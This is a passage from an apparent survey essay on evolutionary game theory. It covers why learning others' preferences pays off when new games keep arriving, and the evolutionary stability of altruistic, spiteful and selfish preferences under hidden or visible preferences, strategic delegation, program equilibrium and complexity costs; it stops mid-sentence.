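### New games from a growing pool

Suppose two foragers share a meal. The first chooses the lake or the river, and the second then chooses one of the two meals available there. The first forager values trout at 4, crab at 3, berries at 2 and snails at 1. This morning the lake offers trout or snails, and the river offers crab or berries.

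If the second forager prefers trout to snails, the first should go to the lake and get 4. If the second prefers snails, the first should go to the river, because the lake would be worth only 1 to it and the river is worth at least 2. So the first forager only needs to know whether its partner prefers trout or snails.

In the general model, players move one after another and see all earlier moves. The number of stages and the number of actions at each stage are fixed, but the outcomes of each game are drawn at random from a pool. Each position in the order of moves has a large population of players, and players meet at random. They know their own payoffs from every outcome but nobody else's, and after each game they see what everyone chose.

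When the pool contains *m* outcomes, the players play *m*^α games, rounded down, before a new outcome joins it. New outcomes therefore arrive less often when α is higher. With twenty outcomes, the players play 4 games if α is 0.5, 400 if α is 2 and 160,000 if α is 4.

All players take a dominant action if they have one, meaning an action whose worst outcome is better for them than the best outcome of any other action. They differ when they have no dominant action. In an unfamiliar game, a naive player then follows a fixed rule that depends only on its own payoffs, such as going wherever the two meals have the higher average value. When it meets the same game again, its strategy can be as sophisticated as the modeller likes. In longer games, only the subgame that starts with the player's own move has to be familiar.

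A preference-learner records which of two outcomes the other players choose. Once it knows the preferences of everyone who moves after it, it acts on those preferences and its own. Some preference-learners work backwards from the last move, finding the best action at each point given what later players will choose. If everyone does this, the result is a subgame perfect equilibrium. Others have the same information but sometimes use it badly.

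Selection then acts on all these types. After every game, the type that earned the most becomes more common.

### Counting games and pairs

With a pool of twenty meals, the foragers can face 20⁴ = 160,000 games, since any meal can appear in any of the four positions. But the first forager has only 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of meals to learn about. Leaving out games with repeated meals and treating mirror images as the same game reduces the games to 14,535, still more than 75 times the number of pairs.

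When the twentieth meal joins the pool, it adds 19 pairs and 29,679 games. If α is 2, the foragers play 400 games before the next meal arrives. On average, about 74 of those games include the new meal. These 74 games can be enough to show how the second forager ranks most of the new pairs, but they cover only about 0.25% of the new games.

The gap widens as the pool grows. The table shows this for a pool that starts with four outcomes, with α = 2:

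| Outcomes in the pool | Pairs | Possible games | Games played so far | Games played per pair | Most games a player can have seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 160,000 | 2,840 | 15 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 million | 338,320 | 68 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1 trillion | about 334 million | 668 | 0.03% |

By the time the pool has *m* outcomes, the total number of games played is roughly proportional to *m*^(α + 1). This total grows faster than the number of pairs, which is roughly proportional to *m*², if α is above 1, and more slowly than the number of possible games, *m*⁴, if α is below 3. With *A* actions at each stage, a two-stage game has *A*² possible endings, so the upper limit on α becomes *A*² − 1.

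These are the bounds in Robalino and Robson's main theorem. If α lies between 1 and *A*² − 1 (3 with two actions, 8 with three), the preference-learners who play the equilibrium eventually make up almost the whole population in every position except the last, where players have nobody to predict. Play also approaches the equilibrium in almost every game.

The upper bound follows from the count, but the lower bound is harder to prove, because having time to see every pair doesn't guarantee that every pair comes up. First movers may keep avoiding the moves that would lead to a particular choice. Robalino and Robson prove that the share of unknown pairs still tends to zero.

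Knowing the partner's preferences helps in many of the new games. Suppose the two foragers' preferences are unrelated. In a third of games with four different meals, the first forager has a dominant action. In another third, one place offers the best and the worst of the four meals, as in the example, and any naive rule gives the wrong choice half the time. In the remaining third, one place offers the best and the third best, and going there is right three times in four. The best naive rule therefore gives the wrong choice in a quarter of new games.

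### When novelty is too fast or too slow

If α is below 1, new pairs arrive faster than anyone can learn them. Both types then mostly rely on their default behavior for when they lack information, and the outcome depends on which type has the better default. Robalino and Robson point out that naive players can at best draw unless the modeller gives them a cleverer default.

If α is above *A*² − 1, naive players who move just before the last stage eventually reach a point where they have seen most of the games they face before. If they respond well the second time they play a game, they may do as well as the preference-learners.

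Longer games are harder for naive players. In a game with three stages and two actions at each stage, the first mover faces eight possible endings, and a naive first mover can keep up only if α is above 7. The threshold for preference-learners remains 1. For example, suppose one forager chooses the lake or the river, a second chooses which bank to search, and a third picks the meal. Once everyone knows the third forager's preferences, they know which meal each bank leads to, so the second forager's choice of bank reveals which of those two meals it prefers. Preference-learners can infer this because they all know that some of the second foragers play the equilibrium.

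Preference-learners could keep up with even faster novelty if they assumed that other players' preferences are transitive. If the second forager has chosen trout over crab and crab over snails, they could infer that it prefers trout to snails. Robalino and Robson don't model this kind of inference, but they suggest, based on Kalai's results about learning rankings, that it might lower the threshold from 1 to as little as 0.

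The theorem describes the long run, with no estimate of how long that takes to reach. Preference-learners can play arbitrarily badly before they know the other players' preferences without affecting the result, because a small number always survive and they recover later. In a finite population, they could die out before they recover.

### The cost of sophistication

Earlier work found less reason to expect clever players to win. Robson and Robalino's later survey describes a 1993 model by Stahl in which players who reason about the game compete with players who each have one fixed strategy. Players whose fixed strategy happens to be right can't be displaced, and they can drive the reasoners to extinction if reasoning requires giving up some payoff. Robson and Robalino also report Gauer and Kuzmics's result that, in games of conflict, players sometimes give up a little payoff to learn an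 opponent's preferences, but not always.

In those models, the strategic environment stays the same, so a player who finds the right strategy by luck can stay right forever. When new games keep arriving, every naive rule is wrong in a positive share of them. For any particular sequence of games, some naive rule would have made every choice correctly. But there are infinitely many possible rules and only finitely many in the population, so nobody could have picked that one without knowing which games were coming.

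The advantage therefore doesn't shrink to zero as the population evolves, so a small cost can't reverse it. Robalino and Robson prove that their theorem still holds if preference-learners pay a low enough fixed cost in every game. Suppose, as in one of their examples, that payoffs are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. A first mover who can predict the second mover gets the larger of two random payoffs, which averages 1.667. The best naive rule, which picks the move with the higher average payoff, gets 1.617. The preference-learner stays ahead if the cost is below 0.05 per game, or 3% of what it earns.

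This protection applies only when new games arrive at an intermediate rate. If they arrive slowly enough for naive players to learn most of them, or so fast that nobody learns anything, even a small disadvantage to learning preferences might favour the naive players.

Memory requirements could instead favor learning preferences. To know the right response to every game with twenty outcomes, a naive player must store 160,000 entries, while a preference-learner needs 190 for each position it has to predict. Robalino and Robson therefore suspect that accounting for all the resources each player needs would strengthen their result, but their model doesn't penalize memory use.

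### Learning preferences or learning parts of games

Some of this advantage has little to do with preferences. A first forager could notice that its partner takes trout whenever the choice is between trout and snails, without inferring that the partner prefers trout. It would be learning the partner's responses to parts of games.

Monte, Robalino and Robson (2012) concede in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* that, in an earlier version of the model, naive players would do as well as preference-learners in two-stage games if they formed beliefs about subgames instead of whole games. With three or more stages, they would do worse than preference-learners but better than ordinary naive players. So in two-stage games, the preference-learners' advantage over ordinary naive players comes from breaking games into reusable parts.

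What preferences add is a connection between the parts. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017), in *Applying "Theory of Mind"*, separate the two effects. In their model, the first mover sees how the second mover would choose in a random sample of games, and then has to play another random game. They ask how many examples the first mover needs to be right with a given probability, whatever the second mover's preferences:

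| What the first mover learns | Examples needed, with *N* outcomes | Effect of doubling *N* |
|---|---|---|
| A response to each whole game | Proportional to *N*⁴ | 16 times as many |
| The second mover's choice from each pair | Proportional to *N*² | 4 times as many |
| A transitive ranking | Proportional to *N* | Twice as many |

The proof uses the same learning theory as Kalai's result on rankings. Kimbrough and colleagues accept that one could draw the line between naive and sophisticated players at transitivity, since learning pairs in some ways extends learning games. On that view, the gain from *N*⁴ to *N*² comes from recording choices by pair instead of by game, and the gain from *N*² to *N* comes from treating the other player as an agent with preferences.

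### Do people learn each other's preferences?

A clever action doesn't usually reveal how an animal came to do it. When groups of vervet monkeys fight, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives a false leopard alarm, and everyone scatters. Robalino and Robson note that the caller may know that the others fear leopards, or it may once have called by accident and repeated what worked. One has to see what happens in new situations to tell these explanations apart.

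Kimbrough and colleagues ran this experiment with 174 students in 20 sessions. Half moved first and half moved second, and they kept these roles for 90 rounds with changing partners. Each game used four of seven possible outcomes, which make 105 different games and 21 pairs of outcomes. Participants saw their own payoff from each outcome but only a question mark in place of the other player's. They knew that each of their own payoffs always came with one fixed payoff for the other player. After every round, first movers saw their partner's choice and how often pairs of players in the session had reached each outcome.

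First movers with a dominant action took it in 92% of cases. When they had none but the right action had the higher average payoff, they chose it in 84% of cases. Neither kind of game reveals much about learning, so the experimenters removed games with dominant actions after round 15 and those in which comparing averages gave the right answer after round 30. Performance dropped and then slowly improved. In these last 60 rounds, first movers were right 48% of the time when the wrong action had the higher average payoff, and 69% of the time when the averages were equal.

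To see what first movers had learned, the researchers compared their choices with what their earlier partners had revealed:

| What the first mover's own experience provided | Increase in correct choices |
|---|---|
| The same game had come up before | 5 percentage points |
| The game was new, but past partners' choices from the relevant pairs gave the answer | 9 percentage points |
| The game was new, and the answer also required transitivity | 4.5 percentage points |

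The 9-point increase is good evidence that people apply what they learn about others to new games. The evidence that they use transitivity is weak, since the last increase was only marginally significant. None of the three increases was significant when the researchers used the choices of all second movers in the session instead of those of the first mover's own partners. People seem to have largely ignored the public information, although the theory assumes that players use all of it.

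An increase of 9 points is also far below what the model's preference-learners would achieve, because they would always be right once they had the necessary information. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest adding this kind of inference to existing models of learning, and don't claim that their theory best describes how people learn in games.

Participants also filled in the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire about traits that are more common among autistic people. The researchers used it because psychologists have linked autism to difficulty working out what others think and want. As far as they knew, no participant had a diagnosis. When the answer required transitivity, participants with a low score of 13.5 gained 13 percentage points, while those with a high score of 26 lost 6, a statistically significant difference. When past choices gave the answer directly, low scorers gained 11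 points and high scorers gained 8, which is too close to count as a difference.

This fits the idea that inferring preferences draws on a wider ability to understand other minds. But the scores also predicted how much participants gained from having seen the same game before. Low scorers gained 12 points and high scorers gained 1. Remembering a game doesn't require insight into the other player, so the questionnaire may measure something more general. Robson and Robalino add that researchers have criticised the supposed link with autism, because language difficulties may explain why autistic children fail some tests of understanding others' beliefs.

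The experiment tests whether people can learn preferences, but it does not test whether this ability would win an evolutionary contest. Learning game by game was much easier in the experiment than in the model, because the seven outcomes never changed and only 17 to 27 different games came up in the last 60 rounds of each session.

### What the result depends on

Preference-learners can trust what they see only if other players don't hide their preferences. Suppose the second forager likes crab best, then trout, then snails. If all second foragers took snails instead of trout at the lake, first foragers would conclude that they prefer snails and would go to the river, where the second foragers could have crab. This pretence would benefit all second foragers, but in a large population one forager's choice doesn't noticeably affect what others believe, so each does better by taking the trout.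 In a small group where the same players keep meeting, players could benefit from hiding a preference.

Players also have to act on their preferences when the choice is easy. Robalino and Robson assume that everyone takes a dominant action when they have one, so the last mover always chooses its preferred outcome. They argue that selection would produce this behaviour anyway, because players who did otherwise would become very rare. In the experiment, second movers took the better of their two options only 86% of the time, apparently because some misunderstood the task. First movers did better when their past partners had taken the better option more often.

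The model also assumes that preferences never change and that everyone in the same position has the same ones. If the second foragers came to prefer snails to trout, old records would mislead the first foragers. The change could affect up to 1,596 of the 160,000 games, the number in which trout and snails are the two meals at one of the places. A preference-learner would have to correct one entry, while a naive player would have to relearn each of those games. Robalino and Robson think this flexibility is a further argument for learning preferences, but they don't model it. Differences between individuals are a greater burden, because a forager would need a separate record for each partner.

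The result also covers only games in which players move in turn. In these games, if everyone has strict preferences, working backwards gives a single equilibrium, so a player who knows the others' preferences can predict their choices. When players move at the same time, there may be several equilibria. Monte and colleagues say this makes it hard to separate uncertainty about what others want from uncertainty about which equilibrium they will play. Robson and Robalino list such games as a subject for future work.

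### Why a player needs preferences of its own

In all these models, both kinds of player already know how much they value each outcome. Monte and colleagues explicitly assume that everyone has a suitable utility function. The models therefore compare ways of learning about others, not agents with and without utility functions.

Selection in the model also acts on full strategies. Robalino and Robson stress that it doesn't matter what preference-learners think, or whether they think at all, as long as their actions depend on past choices in the right way. The winning strategy uses a compact record of other players' preferences.

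Being able to predict others in new games still gives some indirect support for selecting a utility function, because it makes a utility function more useful. Suppose the first forager can predict that its partner will choose trout at the lake and crab at the river. It then has to decide whether trout or crab is better for itself. A single ranking of the twenty meals would let it decide this for every pair; otherwise, it would need a separate instruction for each prediction.

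The other players must also behave as if they have preferences. If the second forager chose trout over snails at the lake but snails over trout at the river, its past choices between pairs of meals would no longer predict its behavior. If its choice depended in an arbitrary way on all four meals on offer, the first forager would have to learn every game separately. But it would not matter to the first forager whether selection had given its partner a utility function or a table of responses that happened to follow a ranking.

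## Does selecting preferences produce the same behaviour as selecting strategies?

Selecting preferences leads to nearly the same behaviour as selecting strategies if agents can't see one another's preferences. If they can, an agent's preferences also affect how others act towards it, and selection can favour agents that want something other than their own fitness.

Much of the research uses a game from a 1998 paper by Bester and Güth, which DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, call the externality game. Each of two foragers decides how hard to fish. A forager that puts in effort *a* while its partner puts in *b* has a fitness of

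*a*(κ*b* + *m* − *a*).

The basic return to effort is *m*, and κ is the effect of the partner's effort on that return. The foragers help each other if κ is positive, perhaps by driving fish into each other's nets, and leave fewer fish for each other if κ is negative. The examples below use *m* = 1.

A selfish forager, which wants only its own fitness, does best with an effort of (1 + κ*b*)/2. When κ = 0.5, two selfish foragers each put in 2/3 and get 0.444. They would get 0.5 if both put in 1, but either could then gain by putting in less. When κ = −0.5, two selfish foragers each put in 0.4 and get 0.160, though they would get 0.167 if both put in 1/3.

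Selecting fixed efforts directly gives the same result. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) shows that the only evolutionarily stable effort is *m*/(2 − κ), which is 2/3 in one case and 0.4 in the other.

### When agents can't see one another's preferences

Suppose the selector instead sets each forager's concern for its partner, α, and the forager maximises

its own fitness + α × its partner's fitness.

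A forager with a positive α is altruistic, and one with a negative α is spiteful.

With κ = 0.5, an altruist with α = 1/3 in a selfish population puts in an effort of 0.722. Its partner can't tell it is an altruist and still puts in 2/3. The altruist therefore gets 0.441, less than the 0.444 that selfish foragers get from one another. In a population of such altruists, everyone puts in 0.75 and gets 0.469, but a selfish newcomer puts in 0.688 and gets 0.473. Selection removes altruism in both cases, and the foragers end up putting in 2/3, as they would if selection acted directly on their efforts.

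Several theorems extend this to other games. Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences*, proved that if selection depends on the fitness of agents' actions, the population's actions as a whole must form a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are fitness. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, reached the same conclusion for unobservable preferences, and also showed that every strict equilibrium, in which any player who changed action would do worse, is stable. Alger reports a similar result by Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) for large finite populations. In a small population, one newcomer can noticeably change what everyone else faces, and agents that maximise their own fitness may then be outcompeted.

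Selection on hidden preferences determines behaviour more precisely than it determines preferences, because different preferences can lead to the same behaviour. A forager that simply enjoys putting in an effort of 2/3 does as well among selfish foragers as they do. Alger calls such agents behavioural alikes and proves that selfish preferences are stable against all preferences except those of behavioural alikes.

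Alger and Weibull (2012) make the strongest claim of equivalence in *Homo Moralis*, concluding that evolutionarily stable strategies are exactly the behaviours that appear in equilibrium when selection acts on hidden preferences. Alger's later survey includes a stag hunt in which the match is less exact. Each of two hunters can catch a hare alone, for a payoff of 1, or go after a stag, for a payoff of 3 if the other hunter does too and 0 if not. If every hunter goes after the stag a third of the time, both choices have an average payoff of 1.

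As a fixed strategy, this mixture isn't evolutionarily stable. Hunters who always choose the hare get 1 whoever they meet, while hunters using the mixture get only 2/3 when they meet a hare hunter. But selfish optimisers would adjust to the newcomers. If a tenth of the population always hunted hares, the rest could hunt the stag 37% of the time, and everyone would again average 1. The mixture can therefore last longer among optimisers, though only while they keep an exact balance between stag and hare.

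### When like meets like

These results assume that agents meet at random. Alger and Weibull allow members of a rare type to meet their own kind with probability *r*, for instance because relatives live near one another. If the other foragers put in effort *x*, a rare forager that puts in *z* then has an average fitness of

(1 − *r*) × (fitness from *z* against *x*) + *r* × (fitness from *z* against *z*).

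Alger and Weibull prove that the stable preference has this same form. They call an agent with such preferences *homo moralis* because it gives some weight to its own fitness and some to what its fitness would be if its partner acted as it does. The stable weight on the second part is *r*. Residents with this weight already choose the action that would be best for a rare newcomer, so no newcomer can do better.

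With κ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25, the stable effort is 0.727, which gives a fitness of 0.463. If every type met only its own kind, the stable effort would be 1, which gives a fitness of 0.5. Assortative matching therefore removes the advantage of selfish preferences, but both kinds of selection still produce the same behaviour. Selection on fixed efforts would also produce 0.727 under the same matching, because the same formula gives the average fitness of a rare fixed effort.

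Altruism with α = *r* would lead to the same effort in this game, but it can fail in the stag hunt. If everyone hunts hares, an altruist has no reason to hunt the stag alone, since it would lose a hare and its partner would gain nothing. *Homo moralis* would hunt the stag if *r* were above 1/3, because it also considers what would happen if its partner did the same.

### Preferences as commitments

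The results change when foragers can see each other's preferences and play the equilibrium that follows from them. The table gives a forager's fitness against a selfish partner, and against one with the concern that will turn out to be stable:

| Game | The forager's own concern | Against a selfish partner | Against a partner with the stable concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.5 | Selfish | 0.4444 | 0.4649 |
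| κ = 0.5 | Altruistic, α = 1/3 | 0.4463 | 0.4688 |
| κ = −0.5 | Selfish | 0.1600 | 0.1558 |
| κ = −0.5 | Spiteful, α = −0.2 | 0.1607 | 0.1563 |

When κ = 0.5, a selfish forager that meets an altruist expects the altruist to work harder, which makes the selfish forager's own effort more productive. The selfish forager therefore raises its effort from 0.667 to 0.682, and the altruist gets 0.4463 instead of 0.4444. The selfish partner gains even more, but altruists are rare at first, so most selfish foragers meet one another and get 0.4444.

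We can find the stable concern from the way foragers respond to each other. A forager with concern α responds to effort *b* with

*m*/2 + κ(1 + α)*b*/2,

so each extra unit of effort from one forager draws κ(1 + α)/2 extra units from the other. Take a population in which everyone has the same concern, and let one forager work slightly harder. Before its partner responds, this costs the forager α times what the partner gains, because its utility already balances the two. The partner's response then returns κ(1 + α)/2 times that same gain. The cost and the return cancel when α = κ(1 + α)/2, which gives

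α = κ/(2 − κ).

Possajennikov showed in 2000 that this is the only evolutionarily stable concern in this game. When κ = 0.5, the stable concern is α = 1/3, and fitness rises from 0.444 to 0.469. Full efficiency would require α = 1. When κ = −0.5, the stable concern is α = −0.2, so the stable foragers are spiteful. Each overfishes to make the other hold back, but because both do this, fitness falls from 0.160 to 0.156.

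Alger and Weibull found the same pattern in a wider class of games, according to Alger. Altruism is stable when more effort from one player makes the other's effort more productive, spite when it makes the other's effort less productive, and selfishness when it makes no difference.

*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) explains why such biases are so common. A bias affects an agent's fitness directly, through its own actions, and indirectly, through the actions of others. For a small bias the direct effect is negligible, because the agent's action is still close to the best one, but the indirect effect may not be. In the foragers' game with κ = 0.5, an altruist with α = 0.1 would lose 0.0003 against a selfish partner that didn't respond to its altruism, but gains 0.0012 overall when the partner responds. Heifetz and colleagues report that in almost every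 game, some degree of almost any kind of bias benefits the agent that has it.

Preferences don't have to be visible in every meeting. Heifetz and colleagues also model agents that see each other's preferences in only some of their meetings. If the foragers saw each other's preferences in half of their meetings, the stable concern would be about 0.15 with κ = 0.5.

### Choosing a delegate's incentives

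People can deliberately use preferences as commitments. In strategic delegation, a principal gives a delegate incentives that differ from the principal's own interests to influence a rival. Heifetz and colleagues trace the idea to Schelling's 1960 work on commitment and to later papers by Fershtman and Judd and by Katz.

Suppose the foragers are two managers, and their owners receive the catch. When κ = −0.5, each owner does better with a spiteful manager, whichever kind the rival hires. Both therefore hire spiteful managers and get less than they would with selfish ones, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When κ = 0.5, each owner does better with an altruistic manager, and both gain. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed in 1991 that owners can achieve full cooperation through delegates if the contracts are public. A contract that is secret, or that the owner could secretly replace, wouldn't influence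 the rival.

Against a rival that responds, a visible order to the manager can be as useful to the owner as a visible change in what the manager wants. For example, with κ = 0.5, an owner could publicly order its manager to put in 0.714 whatever happens. A selfish rival would respond by putting in 0.679, and the owner would get 0.4464, slightly more than it would get from an altruistic manager with α = 1/3.

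### Allowing any utility function

The stable concern of κ/(2 − κ) beats every other concern of the same form, but a selector might have other utility functions available. Dekel and colleagues allowed every possible utility function in games with finitely many actions, and proved that only efficient outcomes can be stable when preferences are visible. Wang and Wu note that this result also holds when preferences are almost perfectly visible, and that the result for hidden preferences holds when they are almost perfectly hidden.

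The proof uses an idea that Robson described in 1990, the secret handshake. Suppose everyone is an altruist with the stable concern of 1/3, puts in 0.75 and gets 0.469. Newcomers then arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes, so every effort is a best response for them. They can put in 0.75 with the altruists, earning the same 0.469, and put in 1 with each other, earning 0.5. However rare the newcomers are, they do slightly better than the altruists on average.

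The newcomer's utility function assigns the same value to every action, so it does not guide the newcomer's choice. The newcomer's behaviour depends entirely on its rule for choosing among equally good actions, which is a response function. The efficiency result therefore relies on an agent whose strategy determines its behaviour, although the model formally selects its preferences.

### Allowing fixed actions

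DiGiovanni and colleagues widen the range of competing agents in a different way, by letting optimisers with any concern α compete with agents that always take the same action. Every agent can see which kind of agent it faces, and optimisers respond to both fixed-action agents and other optimisers.

Their Proposition 1 covers symmetric two-player games in which every pair of concerns leads to a single equilibrium. A population is neutrally stable if a rare alternative trait can match the common one but not beat it. In these games, two kinds of population are neutrally stable, though neither is evolutionarily stable: one in which everyone always takes the action that selfish agents would take in equilibrium, and one in which everyone has a concern that is neutrally stable among optimisers.

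In the foragers' game with κ = 0.5, the fixed action is an effort of 2/3. Altruists can't invade a population of foragers that always put in 2/3, because those foragers don't respond to altruism. An altruist with α = 1/3 gets 0.441 from them, the same as when nobody could see its preferences. Selfish optimisers get 0.444 and can coexist with the fixed type.

The altruistic population is safe from fixed actions for a different reason. If a forager always puts in *a*, an altruist responds with 0.5 + *a*/3, so the forager's fitness is

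1.25*a* − (5/6)*a*².

The highest value is 0.469, at *a* = 0.75, which is what the altruists already get from one another. The general proof relies on the fact that, for any action, an optimiser with a suitable concern would choose it against the residents. So if no concern can beat the residents, no fixed action can either.

However, a forager that always puts in 0.75 does as well as the altruists, and chance could make it more common. It doesn't respond to its partner, so a selfish optimiser can exploit it and get 0.473. Once about half the population is this fixed type and the rest are altruists, rare selfish optimisers do better than both. The prediction that altruism will prevail therefore depends on excluding fixed actions. It would also matter if running a decision rule lowered a forager's payoff, because that would break the tie between the altruists and the fixed type.

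### Hiding preferences and choosing partners

If agents can see each other's preferences, they have an incentive to fake their own. Robson and Samuelson objected in 2011 that any signal of an agent's preferences is itself a product of evolution, so a model can't assume that signals are honest. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point to results showing that players who meet repeatedly can learn each other's utility functions under certain conditions.

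*Coevolution of deception and preferences* models agents that inherit both a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication. Greater sophistication itself reduces fitness. When two agents differ in sophistication, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the other agent's preferences and chooses what that agent believes about the deceiver's next action. If deception fails, or the two are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences.

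In almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable in this model, even if deception is cheap. A version of the secret handshake again provides the reason, since equally sophisticated agents can recognise one another. If players also have an action that punishes a partner, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when

gain from deviating < cost of sophistication ÷ chance of deceiving.

The right-hand side uses the level of sophistication whose cost is lowest relative to its chance of deceiving an agent at the bottom level. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 and defecting against a cooperator gives 4, so the gain is 1. If the best available level costs 0.6 and deceives others half the time, the ratio is 1.2, which exceeds the gain, so cooperation is stable. If it costs 0.4, the ratio is 0.8, and a deceiver gains 0.1 on average after the cost. Cooperation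 is then no longer stable, but mutual defection isn't stable either, because it is inefficient.

Wang and Wu let agents choose their partners. A pair can agree to take turns in different roles, and any two agents can leave their current partners for each other if both prefer to. Suppose one forager holds the net and gets 2 while the other drives the fish and gets 4, and no pair can get more than 6 in total. If two foragers take turns, each averages 3.

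Selfish agents can do badly under these rules because they may settle for an inefficient arrangement. Agents that care only about the pair's total can also do badly, because they are willing to hold the net forever. Wang and Wu find two types that never do worse on average than any competitor, whatever share of the population each has:

- The morally constrained selfish type values its own payoff, but only when the pair's total is as high as possible. Any such forager that averages less than 3 can find another in the same position, and the two can take turns.
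- The parochial efficient type values the pair's total, but only when its partner is of the same type. It therefore seeks out its own kind, and any sacrifice it makes benefits another member of that kind.

If agents can't see one another's types, only the parochial type keeps its advantage. A morally constrained forager might hesitate to leave a bad partner, because a new partner could be a different type that won't take turns. A parochial forager gets no utility from other types, so it loses nothing by switching partners.

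The parochial type's utility depends on who its partner is as well as on the outcome, so its utility function already contains part of a response function.

### Setting response functions directly

A selector can also produce much of this behaviour without giving its agents any preferences. Alger compares the externality game with models by biologists in which two animals repeatedly adjust their efforts to each other. Each animal inherits a rule of the form

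effort = ρ − λ × partner's last effort,

and the two continue until their efforts settle down. With ρ = 1/2 and λ = −1/3, this is exactly how an altruist with α = 1/3 responds when κ = 0.5. If two foragers with this rule start at 2/3, they move to 0.722, then 0.741, and eventually settle at 0.75.

In these models, selection can change both numbers, whereas changing α affects only λ. The biologists found several stable rules. One ignores the partner and always chooses the evolutionarily stable effort, while others respond to the partner. Their models use a different fitness function, so the results don't carry over directly to the foragers.

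Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) considers players that can respond to each other's whole decision rule. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before it acts. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a program can cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, they both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program, because the other player's program would then defect.

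The same method gives the foragers an efficient outcome. With κ = 0.5, a program could put in 1 when it meets a copy of itself and 2/3 when it meets anything else. Two copies then get 0.5 each, compared with 0.469 under the stable level of concern. Any other program gets at most 0.444 against this program.

But programs can sustain bad outcomes. Suppose a program puts in 0.5 with copies of itself and nothing with any other program. Two copies get 0.375 each, less than selfish foragers would, but any other program gets at most 0.25 against them. Even a secret handshake wouldn't help a rare newcomer, because the incumbents would still put in nothing with it. The exact-copy test is also fragile, since a program that behaves identically but has one extra blank line would fail it.

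### When the choice is only a matter of convenience

If other agents can respond only to actions, a selector can usually set either preferences or strategies, whichever is easier. Preferences then have the advantage of covering many situations at once. For example, a selfish forager that knows the game chooses the right effort for either value of κ.

This advantage shrinks when preferences are visible. The stable concern is 1/3 in one game and −0.2 in the other, so the selector has to set a separate number for each game, as it would for fixed efforts. An agent with a single compromise value would lose fitness in at least one of the games.

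Choosing between preferences and strategies is only a matter of convenience if the available strategies include the response functions that the preferences would produce, and others can see the strategies as easily as the preferences. For example, a rule with ρ = 1/2 and λ = −1/3 has the same effect on a partner as an altruistic utility function. The choice matters when one set of options leaves out useful responses. With κ = 0.5, a selector limited to fixed efforts gets 0.444, one limited to concerns gets 0.469, and one that can use programs could get 0.5.

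Preferences may also be easier for others to work out. A forager that knows the game, and knows that its partner has a concern of the form α, can work out α from a single honest reply. If the partner responds to an effort of 2/3 with 0.722, its α must be 1/3, and the forager can predict its reply to any other effort. If the partner had an arbitrary response function, one reply would reveal nothing about its replies to other efforts. A selector that wants its agents' commitments to influence others therefore has a reason to use simple preferences or equally simple response functions.

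## When are fixed responses cheaper than optimising?

Even a tiny penalty for working out an action would break the tie between the altruists and the foragers that always put in 0.75. Game theorists have measured such penalties in several ways, and their results depend on what they count.

### What counts as complexity

In 1986 Rubinstein represented strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma as automata and measured their complexity by the number of states, as Salant later did for choice rules. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, players in Rubinstein's model have lexicographic preferences, favouring an automaton with fewer states only when payoffs are equal.

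Strategies often tie in repeated games. Suppose each player gets 3 a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Tit for tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. If everyone plays it, nobody ever defects, so a player that always cooperates also averages 3 and needs only one state. Without a penalty for complexity, players that always cooperate could become common only by chance. With a lexicographic penalty, which matters only when payoffs tie, selection favours them, and once they are common, defectors can exploit them.

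An automaton is safer if it uses all its states. For example, one automaton starts by defecting, switches to cooperation when the other player defects, and switches back the next time the other player defects. Two copies defect in the first round and cooperate in every later one, so they average almost 3 in a long game. Any single-state player does worse against it. A player that always cooperates meets defection in every round and gets 0, while one that always defects alternates between 1 and 4, averaging 2.5.

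Binmore and Samuelson (1992) showed that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no evolutionarily stable strategies without complexity costs, but does have some with lexicographic costs, which only break ties between equal payoffs. Banks and Sundaram (1990) had found that if the complexity cost also depends on how many different states each state of an automaton can lead to, cooperation disappears and only the equilibria of the one-round game are stable. Van Veelen and García (2019) simulated finite populations with costs large enough to outweigh some payoff, and found that higher costs made cooperation rarer.

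Abreu and Sethi (2003) penalised players for being rational at all, rather than counting the states in their strategies. They found that an arbitrarily small penalty makes fixed behaviour evolutionarily stable in a bargaining game. DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty to the evolution of preferences.

### A single game

In the model, an optimiser incurs a cost ε_R whatever its concern α for its partner, while a forager with a fixed action incurs none. According to Proposition 2, if ε_R is positive, however small, the only stable population is one in which everyone always takes the action that selfish agents would take in equilibrium. This population is also evolutionarily stable, whereas no population is without the cost. The proposition covers symmetric two-player games with a single equilibrium for every pair of concerns and a single best response to every action.

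The proof has two steps. If the others always put in the equilibrium effort, no effort earns more than that one, so an optimiser gets at most the same payoff minus ε_R. If the others are optimisers, a forager that always puts in the effort they settle on draws the same response from them without losing ε_R, so it earns more than they do.

With κ = 0.5, the imitator of the altruists always puts in 0.75. Foragers that always put in 0.688 can invade a population of these imitators, foragers that always put in 0.672 can then invade that population, and so on towards 2/3. Fitness falls from 0.469 to 0.444 as this happens. With κ = −0.5, the same process removes spite, and fitness rises from 0.156 to 0.160.

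The proposition shows which population is stable but not how strongly selection favours it. If ε_R is 0.00001, the imitator's advantage over the altruists is about one part in 47,000, and in a small population chance could easily matter more.

### Several games

A fixed action is cheap partly because the forager faces only one game. If it faces several, it may need a separate action for each. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add a penalty ε_P for every distinct number that a strategy contains. A fixed strategy with *d* different actions costs *d* × ε_P. An optimiser uses the same concern in every game, so it costs ε_P + ε_R however many games there are. On costs alone, optimising is cheaper if

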